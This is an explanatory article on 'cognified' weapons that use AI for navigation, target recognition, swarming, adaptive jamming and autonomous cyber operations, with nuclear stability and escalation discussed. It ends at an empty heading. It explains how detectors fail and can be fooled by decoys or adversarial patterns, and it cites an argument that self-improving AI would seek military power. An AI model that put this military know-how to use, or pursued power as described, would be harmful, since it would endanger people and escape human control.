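# Cognified weapon systems: how AI could make conventional and nuclear weapons smarter and more autonomous

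## What cognified weapons are

A cognified weapon uses artificial intelligence (AI) to perform a function that used to need human perception or judgement. The function may be navigating without a satellite signal, recognising a tank under trees, choosing which of several vehicles to hit, or dividing targets among a dozen drones. The airframe, motor and explosive can stay the same.

The pilot of an ordinary small attack drone flies it through a video link, finds the target, decides to attack and steers until impact. If jamming cuts the link in the last few hundred metres, the drone continues on its existing course and probably misses. With software that compares successive camera images, the pilot still finds the vehicle and marks it on the screen, but the software then keeps the marked shape in the middle of the picture and steers towards it, even if the link is lost. This is terminal guidance,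 which means steering in the last part of the flight, after someone has chosen a target. Other software could search an area for anything resembling a certain class of vehicle, pick one and attack it, even if no person has seen that vehicle.

A drone that keeps tracking a target designated by a person and a drone that picks its own target are both cognified, and they could look identical from the outside. Only the second is an autonomous weapon, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The broader term "cognified" is useful because AI can make a weapon much more capable, and much more alarming to an opponent, while a person still makes every decision to fire.

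### Where the word comes from

Kevin Kelly, an American writer on technology, suggested "cognify" as a new verb for making things smarter, according to the online magazine Big Think. He prefers "smartness" to "intelligence" because the latter carries too much baggage. Kelly says the first industrial revolution put muscle power into objects in the form of steam, petrol and electricity, and the next one will cognify anything that already runs on electricity. The second chapter of his book *The Inevitable* (Kelly, 2016) is titled "Cognifying". It covers AI in general, and in it Kelly lists cheap parallel computation as one of three recent breakthroughs behind AI.

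The word does not seem to have caught on among people who write about military AI. Turchin and Denkenberger do not use it in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, a chapter in a book on AI safety. They argue that an AI capable of improving itself would tend to acquire military power, whatever its final goal, because it would need to defeat or deter rivals. They expressly set aside robots that run on narrow AI (software good at one kind of task), which make up most of our subject here. "Cognified weapon" is a descriptive extension of Kelly's verb and has no standing in law or military doctrine.

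The term "cognified weapon" is also easy to confuse with "cognitive warfare", which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes as an effort to disrupt how a population thinks, for instance by making people distrust information or withdraw from complicated issues. A cognified weapon has the cognition in the weapon itself and may have nothing to do with anyone's beliefs.

### The functions AI can add

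DSIAC (2022), a US Defense Department information centre on weapons technology, gave a webinar that covered perception, guidance and navigation, mission and path planning, "intelligent strategy", modelling of the opponent, and electronic warfare that adjusts itself. With target selection made explicit, the list comes down to roughly six functions:

- Navigation: keeping track of position and course, for example by matching the ground below against a stored map when jamming has drowned out satellite signals.
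- Recognition: sorting what a sensor picks up into classes, such as truck, missile launcher, decoy or bus.
- Target selection: choosing, among the things recognised, which one to attack. A person can keep this function even where software does all the recognising.
- Coordination: passing information between weapons and dividing tasks among them. Weapons that do this form a swarm. A hundred drones that take off together and exchange nothing are just a large salvo.
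- Planning: working out routes and timing, or which weapon to send against which target. Often the software for this sits in a headquarters and not in the weapon. A decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or plans, leaving the order to a person.
- Adaptation: changing behaviour in response to what the opponent does, as when a jammer meets an unfamiliar radar signal and adjusts to it.

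Designers can add these functions separately, and some of them are old. In the 1980s, cruise missiles matched terrain against stored maps using nothing that an engineer today would call AI, and people had already chosen their targets. Weapons can therefore be cognified to different degrees, and asking which functions a weapon has is more informative than asking whether it "has AI".

Cognified weapons don't need anything like general intelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger illustrate this with a self-driving car in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. The car's main goal is to get from A to B, and it revises its subgoals as the route changes. It also has a model of the road that includes the likely effects of its own movements. They argue that the same combination of limited intelligence and limited agency could make a "self-targeting" weapon.

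In their military chapter, Turchin and Denkenberger also list uses of AI above the level of a single weapon: strategic planning, direct control of a country's forces, nuclear early warning and retaliation, the design and manufacture of new weapons, and cyberweapons. Following a 2017 study by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, they treat lethal autonomous weapons as only the lowest layer of military AI. They also consider the possibility that this layer is the safest. This is a conjecture, but a sensible one, because an error in warning or planning software can mislead everyone who relies on it, rather than just hitting the wrong truck as a drone might.

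### Automated, autonomous, and the human's place in the loop

An automated system responds to inputs by following rules its designers fixed beforehand. A pressure mine is a very simple example. An autonomous system starts from a goal or a description and uses sensor data to work out its own actions, so its designers know the kind of thing it will do but not each specific action. There is no sharp border between the two, since a long enough list of rules begins to look like judgement, but the distinction matters for nuclear forces. Turchin and Denkenberger count nuclear weapons among the most automated weapons because planners have taken almost every decision in advance. A warning sets off a preprogrammed chain of events and leaves leaders minutes to decide. This description fits land-based missiles on high alert better than submarine missiles, which can wait. Either kind of force can be heavily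 automated and still need a human order to launch.

Military writers describe the human's role in terms of a loop, the repeated sequence of finding something, identifying it, deciding whether to attack, and attacking. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before the weapon can carry it out. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. The piloted drone and the drone that holds a target its pilot has marked both have a human in the loop, though the second drone's pilot can no longer call off the attack once the link drops. The searching drone has a human on the loop if an operator sees its choice of target in time to cancel the attack. Otherwise, the human is out of the loop.

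These labels can overstate how much control a person has. An operator with ten seconds to decide and no information except what the software displays is formally in the loop but may add very little. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse. A human on the loop may also have only seconds to veto an action, as when a naval gun fires automatically at incoming missiles. Some weapons can be switched between supervised and unsupervised modes, and an outside observer will usually have no way to tell which one was running.

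It matters a good deal which step in a nuclear weapon system runs without a human. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) examines automation of the decision to launch, which it treats as distinct from automation of early warning or targeting. Software that scans satellite images for missile launches can influence a president without being able to fire a weapon. People on both sides of the debate about "AI in nuclear weapons" often conflate these kinds of automation.

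### Two definitions, and no agreed one

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the law of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. As the ICRC explained in its 2021 position, a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile". The user therefore does not choose, and may not know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. This definition does not require AI and is broad enough to include some mines.

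The US Department of Defense counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. The definition appears in Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which it first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It covers weapons with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who can override them. Press usage is often narrower. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* describes an autonomous weapon as one that finds, tracks, selects and attacks its targets without any human supervision, which would exclude weapons that a person monitors and can stop.

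The Pentagon also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The drone with terminal guidance is in this category. Missiles that lock on after launch are too, if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. Whether a missile counts as semi-autonomous can therefore depend on how its crew uses it, so inspecting the hardware isn't enough to classify it.

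Both definitions are based on selecting and attacking targets, but they leave open how specific the human choice must be. Suppose a commander sends a drone to a ten-kilometre stretch of road for one hour, with orders to attack any armoured vehicle. He has chosen the place, the time and the type of target. It is hard to say whether he has selected the targets, and much of the argument about autonomous weapons is about cases like this.

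States have not agreed on a legal definition of autonomous weapon systems, and their negotiating positions conflict. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* offers a scheme for working with this disagreement, in which drafters add or remove components depending on the definition's purpose. The scheme can cover even propaganda campaigns run by AI agents, though the paper concedes that some readers will object. Their objection would be reasonable, because a definition that covers both a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it hits a target) and a stream of fake posts would be difficult to turn into a rule about either.

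### Nuclear terms

A nuclear weapon consists of a warhead, which explodes, and a delivery system, which is the missile, aircraft, submarine or torpedo that carries the warhead to its target. AI can change how a delivery system navigates, hides or evades defences while the warhead remains a decades-old design. Many delivery systems are dual-capable, meaning they can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and an opponent who sees one coming may not be able to tell which it is carrying.

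Early warning means detecting an attack while it is on its way, mainly with satellites that pick up the heat of rocket motors and radars that then track the missiles. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks and procedures used to warn, command and restrain nuclear forces. NC3 includes rules on who may order a nuclear strike. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, has that authority. The article argues more broadly that armed forces are rapidly adopting AI for other purposes but not for nuclear decisions.

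Nuclear deterrence rests largely on the second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. States protect it by putting missiles on submarines, moving launchers around on trucks and burying silos under concrete. Counterforce attacks try to defeat these protections by targeting the opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities (countervalue). An attacker has to find a mobile launcher before hitting it, so recognition software matters to nuclear deterrence even when it runs on a conventional drone.

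Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. Many writers add that none should feel pressure to expand its arsenal quickly. A state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has reason both to strike first and to expand its arsenal quickly. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) describes three ways autonomous systems could affect stability: through early warning and command, through uncrewed nuclear delivery systems, and through the automation of conventional forces. The third is the least obvious and may be the most important. If automation gives one side a large conventional advantage, or only appears to, the weaker side may rely more on its nuclear weapons.

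Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and it can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses a threshold, for example by bombing an airfield because the enemy's nuclear bombers are there. Inadvertent escalation also starts with a deliberate act, but the attacker doesn't expect it to cross the opponent's threshold. For example, drones might destroy a radar that the attacker takes for ordinary air defence but that the defender uses to watch for nuclear missiles. The sharing of platforms, sensors, bases or networks between conventional and nuclear forces is called entanglement. Accidental escalation starts with something nobody in authority intended, such as a false alarm, a malfunction or a strike on the wrong site because software mistook one building for another.

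More reliable software would reduce the last kind of accident. It would not have helped in the radar case, where the drones worked perfectly but the attacker had a mistaken belief about the defender.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on cognified weapons is of several kinds, each with limits. Engineering analysis can establish what a design could do in principle. Combat shows what weapons have done, but the belligerents write most of the records and seldom reveal how much the software decided. Official documents and legal texts establish what governments have declared or promised, which may differ from what they do. Strategic theory works out incentives, and models quantify them, but only as reliably as their assumptions allow. The history of nuclear accidents offers real cases but is short, and in experiments on escalation neither the people nor the language models face real consequences.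 No nuclear-armed states have fought a major war with AI in use on both sides, so the gravest questions can't be answered from experience, and much of the subject remains forecast. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, describe the study of its impacts as still at an early stage. Maas and colleagues think AI in, around or against nuclear weapons could make escalation more likely in six ways, but they base this on arguments about mechanisms rather than counts of events. Forecasts with dates can be checked against events. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, had cited a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of the chance of an autonomous assassination by 2025, and the question resolved "no" in January 2025. The charity considers the result close, citing early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces before it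 fires.

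## What AI adds to a weapon, and how each function works

### Homing and map-matching before modern AI

Engineers gave weapons some of these functions long before anyone trained a neural network. The US Navy's Mk 24 torpedo, which sank its first submarine in May 1943, had four underwater microphones around its middle, on the left, right, top and bottom. The Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, an instalment in a history of torpedoes, describes how it steered. The torpedo's body muffled sound from the opposite side, so a propeller to the left produced a stronger signal in the left microphone. A circuit subtracted one signal from the other and turned the rudder towards the louder side. A similar circuit controlled depth.

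The Mk 24 could not distinguish a submarine from anything else that made noise. To protect ships, its designers made the homing shut off if the torpedo rose above about 40 feet. Allied aircraft also avoided dropping homing torpedoes when working with their own surface vessels. Even so, one chased HMS Biter, a British aircraft carrier. Some later torpedoes sent out pulses of sound and steered by the echo, but the seabed and the surface also return echoes. On one model, designers had to make the receiver switch off briefly after each pulse to stop the torpedo from homing on the sea itself.

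For cruise missiles, the problem was navigation. An inertial guidance system estimates a missile's position by adding up its accelerations since launch, and small errors accumulate over a long flight. Golden (1980), in *Terrain Contour Matching (TERCOM)*, credits the aircraft company Chance-Vought with proposing a remedy in the late 1950s. The missile measures the rise and fall of the ground beneath it and looks for the same profile in a stored map.

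Designers added a camera to the American Tomahawk missile for its most precise position corrections. Irani and Christ's *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching* describes how it works. Before the mission, planners reduce a reconnaissance photograph of a chosen spot to a coarse grid of black and white cells. Near that spot, the missile photographs the ground and reduces its own picture in the same way. It then compares its picture with the planners' grid at every possible position and counts the cells that match. About half the cells match by chance at a wrong position, but more should match at the right one, so the missile takes the position with the highest count as its location.

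A single picture can produce its highest count in the wrong place, so the earlier version of the system took three pictures in a row and accepted a fix only if at least two agreed with the missile's known motion. A later version shifts the counts from several pictures to allow for that motion and adds them together. The counts for the true position then build up in one place while the chance matches even out, so the sum can reveal a position that no single picture shows. If the errors in the pictures are independent, their scatter falls with the square root of the number of pictures, so nine pictures cut it to a third.

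Shadows move during the day and trees lose their leaves, so analysts had to forecast when each stored map would work. The technique is still useful where jamming blocks satellite navigation. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, said in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that her company compares camera images with a map for the final correction.

### What a learned model changes

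An engineer can build "steer towards the louder side" into a circuit, but nobody can write a rule that covers every way a tank might look, from any angle, half hidden by trees or coated in snow. Designers instead train a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They feed it pictures that people have labelled, and after each batch a training procedure changes the parameters slightly so that the network's answers come closer to the labels. Once the network performs well enough, they usually freeze the parameters, so a weapon carrying it normally does not learn in flight.

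Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that AI in drones mostly means a computing system that compares camera images with preloaded examples and steers towards the match, without understanding the situation as an operator does. His description fits simple systems that store sample images. A trained network keeps only its parameters. This lets it recognise a tank in a pose that was in none of its training pictures, but also means nobody can look up the example that led to a wrong answer.

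Older weapons were easier to predict. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) contrasts modern systems with the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s that homes on radar emissions. Harpy can choose its own target, but it does so with a simple tracking function that engineers understand. The paper lists three additional problems for weapons that depend on machine learning: people can't easily interpret their decisions, their behaviour can shift with new inputs, and their performance can decline after deployment. The first applies to nearly any large network. The other two depend on how far conditions move away from the training data and whether anyone updates the model.

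### From image to steering

Chakour's 2022 report for DSIAC, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Weapons Systems*, divides an autonomous machine's software into perception, planning and control. The drone from the earlier example, which keeps tracking a marked vehicle after jamming cuts the link, illustrates this sequence. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone in use in Ukraine, can complete an attack by itself once a person has selected the target.

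**Sensor.** A camera, heat sensor or radar turns the scene into a grid of numbers. Some machines combine several sensors because a camera shows shape, while a laser or radar measures distance or speed.

**Detector.** A neural network draws boxes around parts of the image and gives each box a class and a score, such as "truck, 0.83". The score may be a poor guide to how often the detector is right, even though it looks like a probability. Some detectors process the image in a single pass, which is fast. Others first propose regions and then examine each one, which takes longer but tends to be more accurate. Chakour gives 2021 scores of 80.7% for YOLO, the best-known family of single-pass detectors, and 87.7% for a two-stage detector.

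The **tracker** matches the marked truck in one video frame to the same truck in the next. It uses the truck's speed and the drone's own movement to predict where the truck should appear, then looks for a box close to that position. If the truck passes behind a tree, the tracker can continue on the prediction alone for a short time. If two similar trucks cross paths, the software can swap their identities, and the drone may then follow the wrong one.

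The **decision rule** turns a score into an action. With terminal guidance, the pilot has already chosen the target, and the rule only determines whether the track is still good enough to follow. In a weapon that searches for its own targets, the rule could be a threshold, such as attacking any armoured vehicle that scores above 0.9. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed targets.

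**Steering.** Guidance software works out the path, and a control system adjusts the motors or fins to follow it. One classic method is to hold a constant bearing, because if the direction to a target stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two will collide.

AI is used mostly in the early stages of this chain. Chakour found that learning methods offered no general guarantee of stability, which is why designers used conventional control theory for the innermost loops that keep the machine flying. In one hybrid design for a hypersonic weapon re-entering the atmosphere, a neural network predicts how far the weapon will travel, and a conventional calculation takes over if the prediction falls outside acceptable limits. This design matched the best traditional methods in simulation. Chakour also cites a learned guidance rule that hit its target 63% of the time, against 19% for the standard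 method. With a hit rate that low, the standard method was probably working under conditions that didn't suit it, so the result is weak evidence for replacing it.

Even the decision rule can be a conventional one that people write in advance. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system, can engage incoming threats semi-automatically or fully automatically. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission before each deployment and prepares packages of permitted behaviour, which the captain can then activate. The crew makes these decisions weeks ahead, when it has time to think, but it has to guess which situations will arise.

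### How well detectors do on military footage

Militaries have few labelled pictures of enemy vehicles, which makes public models an attractive starting point. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested how well these models perform without being trained for military use. The team, from research institutes and arms companies in six European countries, ran eight families of detector on 3,316 frames filmed in France and Norway. The frames showed people, cars, tanks and other armoured vehicles, sometimes behind trees or in rain. The footage was never public, so no model could have trained on it.

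They scored the models by average precision. For each model, they ranked the detector's boxes from most to least confident and, at each step down the list, calculated what share of the boxes so far were correct and what share of the real objects those boxes had found. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps enough with the one a person drew. The score is the average of the first share over all levels of the second, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

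The best model scored 29.3% overall. On aerial images, a model with extra training on civilian drone footage scored highest, at 27.1%. Under a stricter overlap rule, no model reached 10% on small objects in aerial images, which are what a drone sees first. Larger models generally did better.

Some of these results understate how well the detectors work. A box that left out a tank's gun barrel could count as a miss, even though it would be good enough for an operator. But the test also treated all vehicles as one class, which made the task easier than telling a tank from a bus. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the effects of viewpoint and place are hard to separate. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Their results are best read as a lower limit on what a state with a large private collection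 of such images could achieve.

### Why most detections can be wrong

Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms if real targets are rare. Suppose a drone surveys an area containing 1,000 objects, of which 5 are missile launchers and the rest are trucks, sheds and farm machinery. Its detector finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. On average it flags 4.75 launchers (95% of 5) and 19.9 other objects (2% of 995), so only about 19% of the objects it flags are launchers.

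In general, if a share *p* of the objects are targets, *d* is the chance of detecting a target and *f* is the chance of flagging a non-target, the share of detections that are right is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The formula shows that reducing false alarms would help more than detecting more targets. Raising the detection rate to 100% lifts the share of detections that are correct only from 19% to 20%, while halving the false-alarm rate lifts it to 32%. For nine in ten detections to be correct, the detector could flag only about one harmless object in 1,900.

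A second sensor can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If both sensors have the error rates above and must agree, they would flag about 4.5 launchers and 0.4 other objects, so 92% of detections would be right. Independence is a strong assumption, because a logging truck with the outline of a launcher may fool both a camera and a radar. Running the same network twice on similar pictures also adds little.

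The same detector pointed at a military column where half the vehicles are targets would be right 98% of the time. A manufacturer could truthfully quote either figure. The arithmetic also makes terminal guidance much easier than autonomous search, because the pilot has already narrowed a thousand objects to one and the software only has to keep tracking it.

### Unfamiliar scenes

These calculations assume that the error rates measured in testing hold in use. They often don't, because the images a weapon processes in use differ from those it was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several forms of this distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, as when snow alters the brightness and contrast of every image. In a label shift, the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same, as when a detector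 tuned where tanks are common is used in a district with hardly any. In a concept shift, the correct label for the same image changes. For example, if an army captures enemy vehicles and starts driving them, a system that recognises enemy vehicles will wrongly label all of them as enemy, even in clear images.

A neural network trained to recognise vehicles in radar images can learn to rely on the ground around them. Synthetic aperture radar images the ground from a moving aircraft, by day or night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, the standard test of recognition in these images has been MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles, on which neural networks now score about 99%. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of each image, where the vehicle stands, leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network trained and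 tested on those frames still identified the missing vehicle 73% of the time, against 10% for guessing, because the ground in the images differed from one vehicle class to another.

Shaya then used a newer collection of images, showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. A network trained on two simple scenes scored 96.8% on new images from those scenes but 22.8% on images from the other three. Hiding the background raised the score in the other three to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors. Most of the drop remained and must have other causes. A larger model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better in the new scenes and relied even more on the background in the familiar ones.

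Accuracy also fell as the viewing angle moved away from those in the training data. With the amount of training data held constant, it averaged 57% when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, and 26% at 45 degrees. Shaya's most worrying result was that recognition got worse when only some vehicle types had this gap. When most types had training images from the test angle but the nearest images of a few were 45 degrees away, the network recognised those few only 9% of the time, compared with 22% when every type had the same gap. It mostly mistook them for types it had been trained on from that angle. A weapon with the same flaw could mistake a rare civilian truck for a familiar military one.

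Telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling a tank from a bus, so the percentages don't carry over directly to weapons. But the fall from 97% to 23% is still a good reason to ask where a manufacturer's test images came from. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a subtler problem, in which developers may train an AI model on many landscapes but field-test it in only one, such as temperate Europe. Each round of adjustment then fits the model more closely to Europe and may worsen its performance in places where it used to work.

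A weapon that could detect when its neural network had become unreliable might hold its fire. The most convenient warning sign is the network's own confidence, but *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows that a common family of methods for judging a radar detector by its own output tends to overestimate its accuracy when conditions change. An alternative is to monitor the incoming data for shifts, which *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines with search-and-rescue drones in mind. Speed matters as well as accuracy, because an alarm that takes several minutes to build up would be useful on a long patrol but useless in a drone's final dive.

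### Decoys and deliberate deception

In war, the opponent also causes distribution shift on purpose. A decoy only has to reproduce the features that the weapon relies on. Anything louder than the submarine would have worked as a decoy against the Mk 24. An inflatable launcher with the right outline may be enough against a weapon that uses a camera and a neural network, though it may also need a heat source if the weapon has a thermal sensor.

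Decoys also lower the base rate. If the defender adds 50 decoys to the 1,000 objects above, and each has a 50% chance of fooling the detector, the expected number of false detections rises from about 20 to 45. Fewer than 10% of detections would then be real targets. An attacker with cheap drones might accept that error rate, but one with only a few expensive missiles could not.

A subtler method exploits weaknesses in the network itself. Researchers have found many images that a network misclassifies even though they differ only slightly from images it classifies correctly. Feldman and colleagues reproduce an example in which a person wearing a printed picture fools an image classifier. They warn that this makes it risky to base weapons on public models, since an opponent can download the same model and search it for weaknesses. Adapting a public model to military images usually changes only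 a small part of the network, so old weaknesses may remain. Feldman and colleagues advise building private models, but the shortage of military images that Liezenga and colleagues describe could make this difficult. Feldman and colleagues also suggest using several different models for the same task, so that one trick doesn't fool them all.

Image recognition is much harder to fool on a moving weapon than in a still photograph. Distance, angle and light change constantly as the weapon approaches, so a pattern that works from one position may fail from the next. Traditional decoys and camouflage are probably the greater problem for now.

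### Launching together and fighting as a swarm

Suppose ten drones each pick one of ten targets at random, without communicating. On average, about 3.5 targets will go unpicked because some drones will choose the same target. (The probability that no drone picks a given target is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%.) If each drone is instead programmed to attack the most conspicuous target, all ten may attack the same truck. A swarm avoids both outcomes by sharing information and dividing the targets among its drones.

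Chakour distinguishes centralised, decentralised and hierarchical control. Under centralised control, one computer collects every drone's position and fuel level and assigns tasks so that the swarm uses the least time or fuel overall. This can give the best plan but fails if the computer or its link is lost. In a decentralised swarm, the drones might hold an auction. Each drone calculates how much time or fuel a task would take and broadcasts the figure, and the drone with the lowest figure takes the task. If that drone is shot down, the others detect that its signals have stopped and repeat the auction. Hierarchical control puts a leader in charge of each small group.

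All of these need communication, which an opponent will jam. Without it, a swarm becomes a salvo. Sharing information also spreads mistakes. If one drone labels a bus as a missile launcher and transmits that label, the others may send more drones to the bus, whereas in a salvo the error would have affected only one weapon.

True swarms seem to be rare. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Shield AI's Hivemind, American software that can coordinate drone swarms, as deployed, and the Chinese drone carrier Jetank as demonstrated. But Transformer reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million prize challenge for voice-controlled autonomous swarms, so it probably didn't yet have a satisfactory one.

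### How many people it takes to supervise

A swarm can keep a human in the loop only if there are enough people to review the targets it proposes. Suppose 200 drones each propose a target every 10 minutes, or 20 proposals a minute in total. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each proposal can handle two a minute, so the swarm needs 10 reviewers. At 5 seconds each, a reviewer can handle 12 a minute, so two are enough. The number of reviewers needed is the number of drones multiplied by the time per decision, divided by the time between each drone's proposals, and rounded up.

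Ten people is the bare minimum, since it leaves no slack. Proposals tend to arrive in bursts, as when a dozen drones reach the same village, and the team could never clear the resulting backlog. Commanders could add staff or reduce the number of proposals. They could also shorten the time spent on each decision, which would let two people do the work of ten with no apparent drawback.

Those 5 seconds look very short when most proposals are wrong. If only 19% are right, as in the example above, reviewers have to reject about 970 of the 1,200 proposals that arrive each hour. If they approve every real target but also let through 10% of the false ones, about 30% of the attacks they authorise will be on the wrong object. Automation bias may make people who work this fast check even less carefully. Reviewers also depend on the picture the drone sends back, so jamming can remove them from the loop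 altogether.

### Jammers that learn an opponent's signals

A conventional jammer compares an incoming radar signal with a library of known radars and uses the response stored for the matching radar. This worked well when a radar's hardware determined its signal. But many modern radars can change their signals in software, so a new pattern may not be in the library.

Cognitive electronic warfare applies machine learning to this problem. The system sorts incoming radar pulses by source, classifies the type of signal and predicts when the next pulse will arrive. It then selects a form of jamming and, in the most ambitious designs, adjusts it based on how the radar reacts. Chakour reviews experiments on most of these steps. In one, a network recognised 12 kinds of radar signal more than 96% of the time, even when the noise was about four times as strong as the signal. In another, networks predicted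 radar-jamming signals with an average accuracy of 92% or more.

A test with 12 known kinds of signal can't show how a learning jammer would handle a thirteenth, and handling unfamiliar signals is the reason to have one. The jammer may also be unable to detect whether it has succeeded, because it can observe a change in the radar's signal but not what the radar operator sees on the screen. An opponent could pretend to be blinded. The British arms company BAE Systems was still developing CHIMERA, a product intended to adapt to hostile signals in real time, when Chakour wrote in 2022.

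### Cyber weapons

Malware has always run without a person steering each step, but people have planned the attacks that use it. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) considers AI agents that would plan and carry out entire cyber operations for a state. Dubber and Lazar use a model by the arms company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into seven stages, from studying the target to achieving the final aim. For every stage except the last, they find AI tools that can already do the work with little or no help.

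In 2025, AI agents were weakest at the last stage, deciding for themselves what to do inside an unfamiliar network. AI systems had done well in hacking contests, but real networks are messier. Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They see the remaining problem as one of integration and expect it to be solved, citing the steady growth in the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

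"Integration" covers many steps. If an attack had seven stages, each succeeded 90% of the time, and any single failure ended it, the attack would succeed less than half the time. But agents can retry, and the field changes so fast that a judgement from 2025 may already be too cautious. The stronger point is that a rogue drone runs out of fuel and a rogue warship runs out of ammunition, while software that copies itself from one computer to another has no such limit. It may therefore be harder to stop than a physical weapon with the same degree of autonomy.

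### Which weapons are in use

The table gives one example from each of seven kinds of weapon, including two that rely on fixed rules.

| Kind | Example | Automated function | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | Neural-network guidance for hypersonic re-entry | Predicts range and corrects the course | Tested, in simulation | Chakour |
| Loitering munition | Lancet (Russia) | Reportedly identifies and attacks targets | Fielded | Simmons-Edler and colleagues |
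| Torpedo | Mk 24 (United States) | Homes on noise by a fixed rule | Fielded in 1943 | Naval Submarine League |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | XQ-58A Valkyrie (United States) | Flies as an autonomous wingman | In development, on data to 2024 | Simmons-Edler and colleagues |
| Air defence | Aegis (United States) | Engages threats under rules the crew has prepared | Fielded | Feldman and colleagues |
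| Jammer | CHIMERA (BAE Systems) | Adapts to hostile signals | In development in 2022 | Chakour |
| Cyber weapon | Fully autonomous cyber agent | Plans and carries out an attack | Proposed; no public evidence of use in 2025 | Dubber and Lazar |

A weapon described as "fielded" may not have its AI switched on. Simmons-Edler and colleagues mark 14 of their 26 systems as deployed, but they include systems with documented "unmanned or AI-centered capabilities", and a drone can be unmanned while a person flies it throughout. They say only that Lancet reportedly has AI-based targeting. Their list is useful for showing how many countries and types of platform are involved, but much less useful for counting autonomous attacks.

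### On board or in the cloud

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, are mostly found in planning and command software, which suits their strengths in summarising reports, answering questions and drafting plans. One experimental planner, COA-GPT, produces and refines military plans within minutes, according to Dubber and Lazar. That is fast for a headquarters but too slow for steering a drone, which has to correct its course many times a second and, at 30 metres a second, covers 1.8 kilometres in a minute.

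Model size is the other obstacle. At one byte per parameter, an image detector with 50 million parameters takes up about 50 megabytes. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes, far more memory than a small, cheap computer has. A bigger computer needs more power and gives off more heat, and a small drone that carries extra battery has less range or carries less explosive. A bigger computer also costs more, which matters when it will be destroyed on its first successful mission. Designers therefore use smaller detectors, which tend to be less accurate. The problem is harder for missiles because they move much faster.

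Weapons have long had limited room for electronics and limited computing power. Engineers working on the wartime Mk 32 torpedo had to fit most of a vacuum-tube sonar into less than two cubic feet in the middle of the body. On the Tomahawk, the computation needed to match images grows with the fourth power of their resolution, so halving the resolution cuts the computation by a factor of 16, which is one reason the missile used coarse black and white cells.

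Drones like those used in Ukraine often divide their computing between the drone and a data centre. Transformer describes a small vision model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, that judges in a split second whether something is a target, while the data centre does everything else. This division became a political issue in early 2026, when OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said that its models would run only in the cloud and never on "edge devices", meaning computers in the weapon itself, and that this would keep them out of fully autonomous weapons. Its rival Anthropic disagreed. According to reporting that Transformer cites, Anthropic sees no sharp line between cloud and weapon, because networks can connect drones in battle to distant data centres.

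Anthropic's technical argument is stronger. A model in the cloud could choose the targets and send them to a hundred drones before the link goes down, and a simple tracker on board each drone could then follow its target and steer the drone to it. OpenAI's rule would stop its models from steering a drone that has lost its connection, but that is the task they are least suited to anyway. The boundary between what runs in the cloud and what runs on board may also move, since smaller language models already run on modest computers and a ship or large aircraft has room for much bigger computers.

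### From the test range to war

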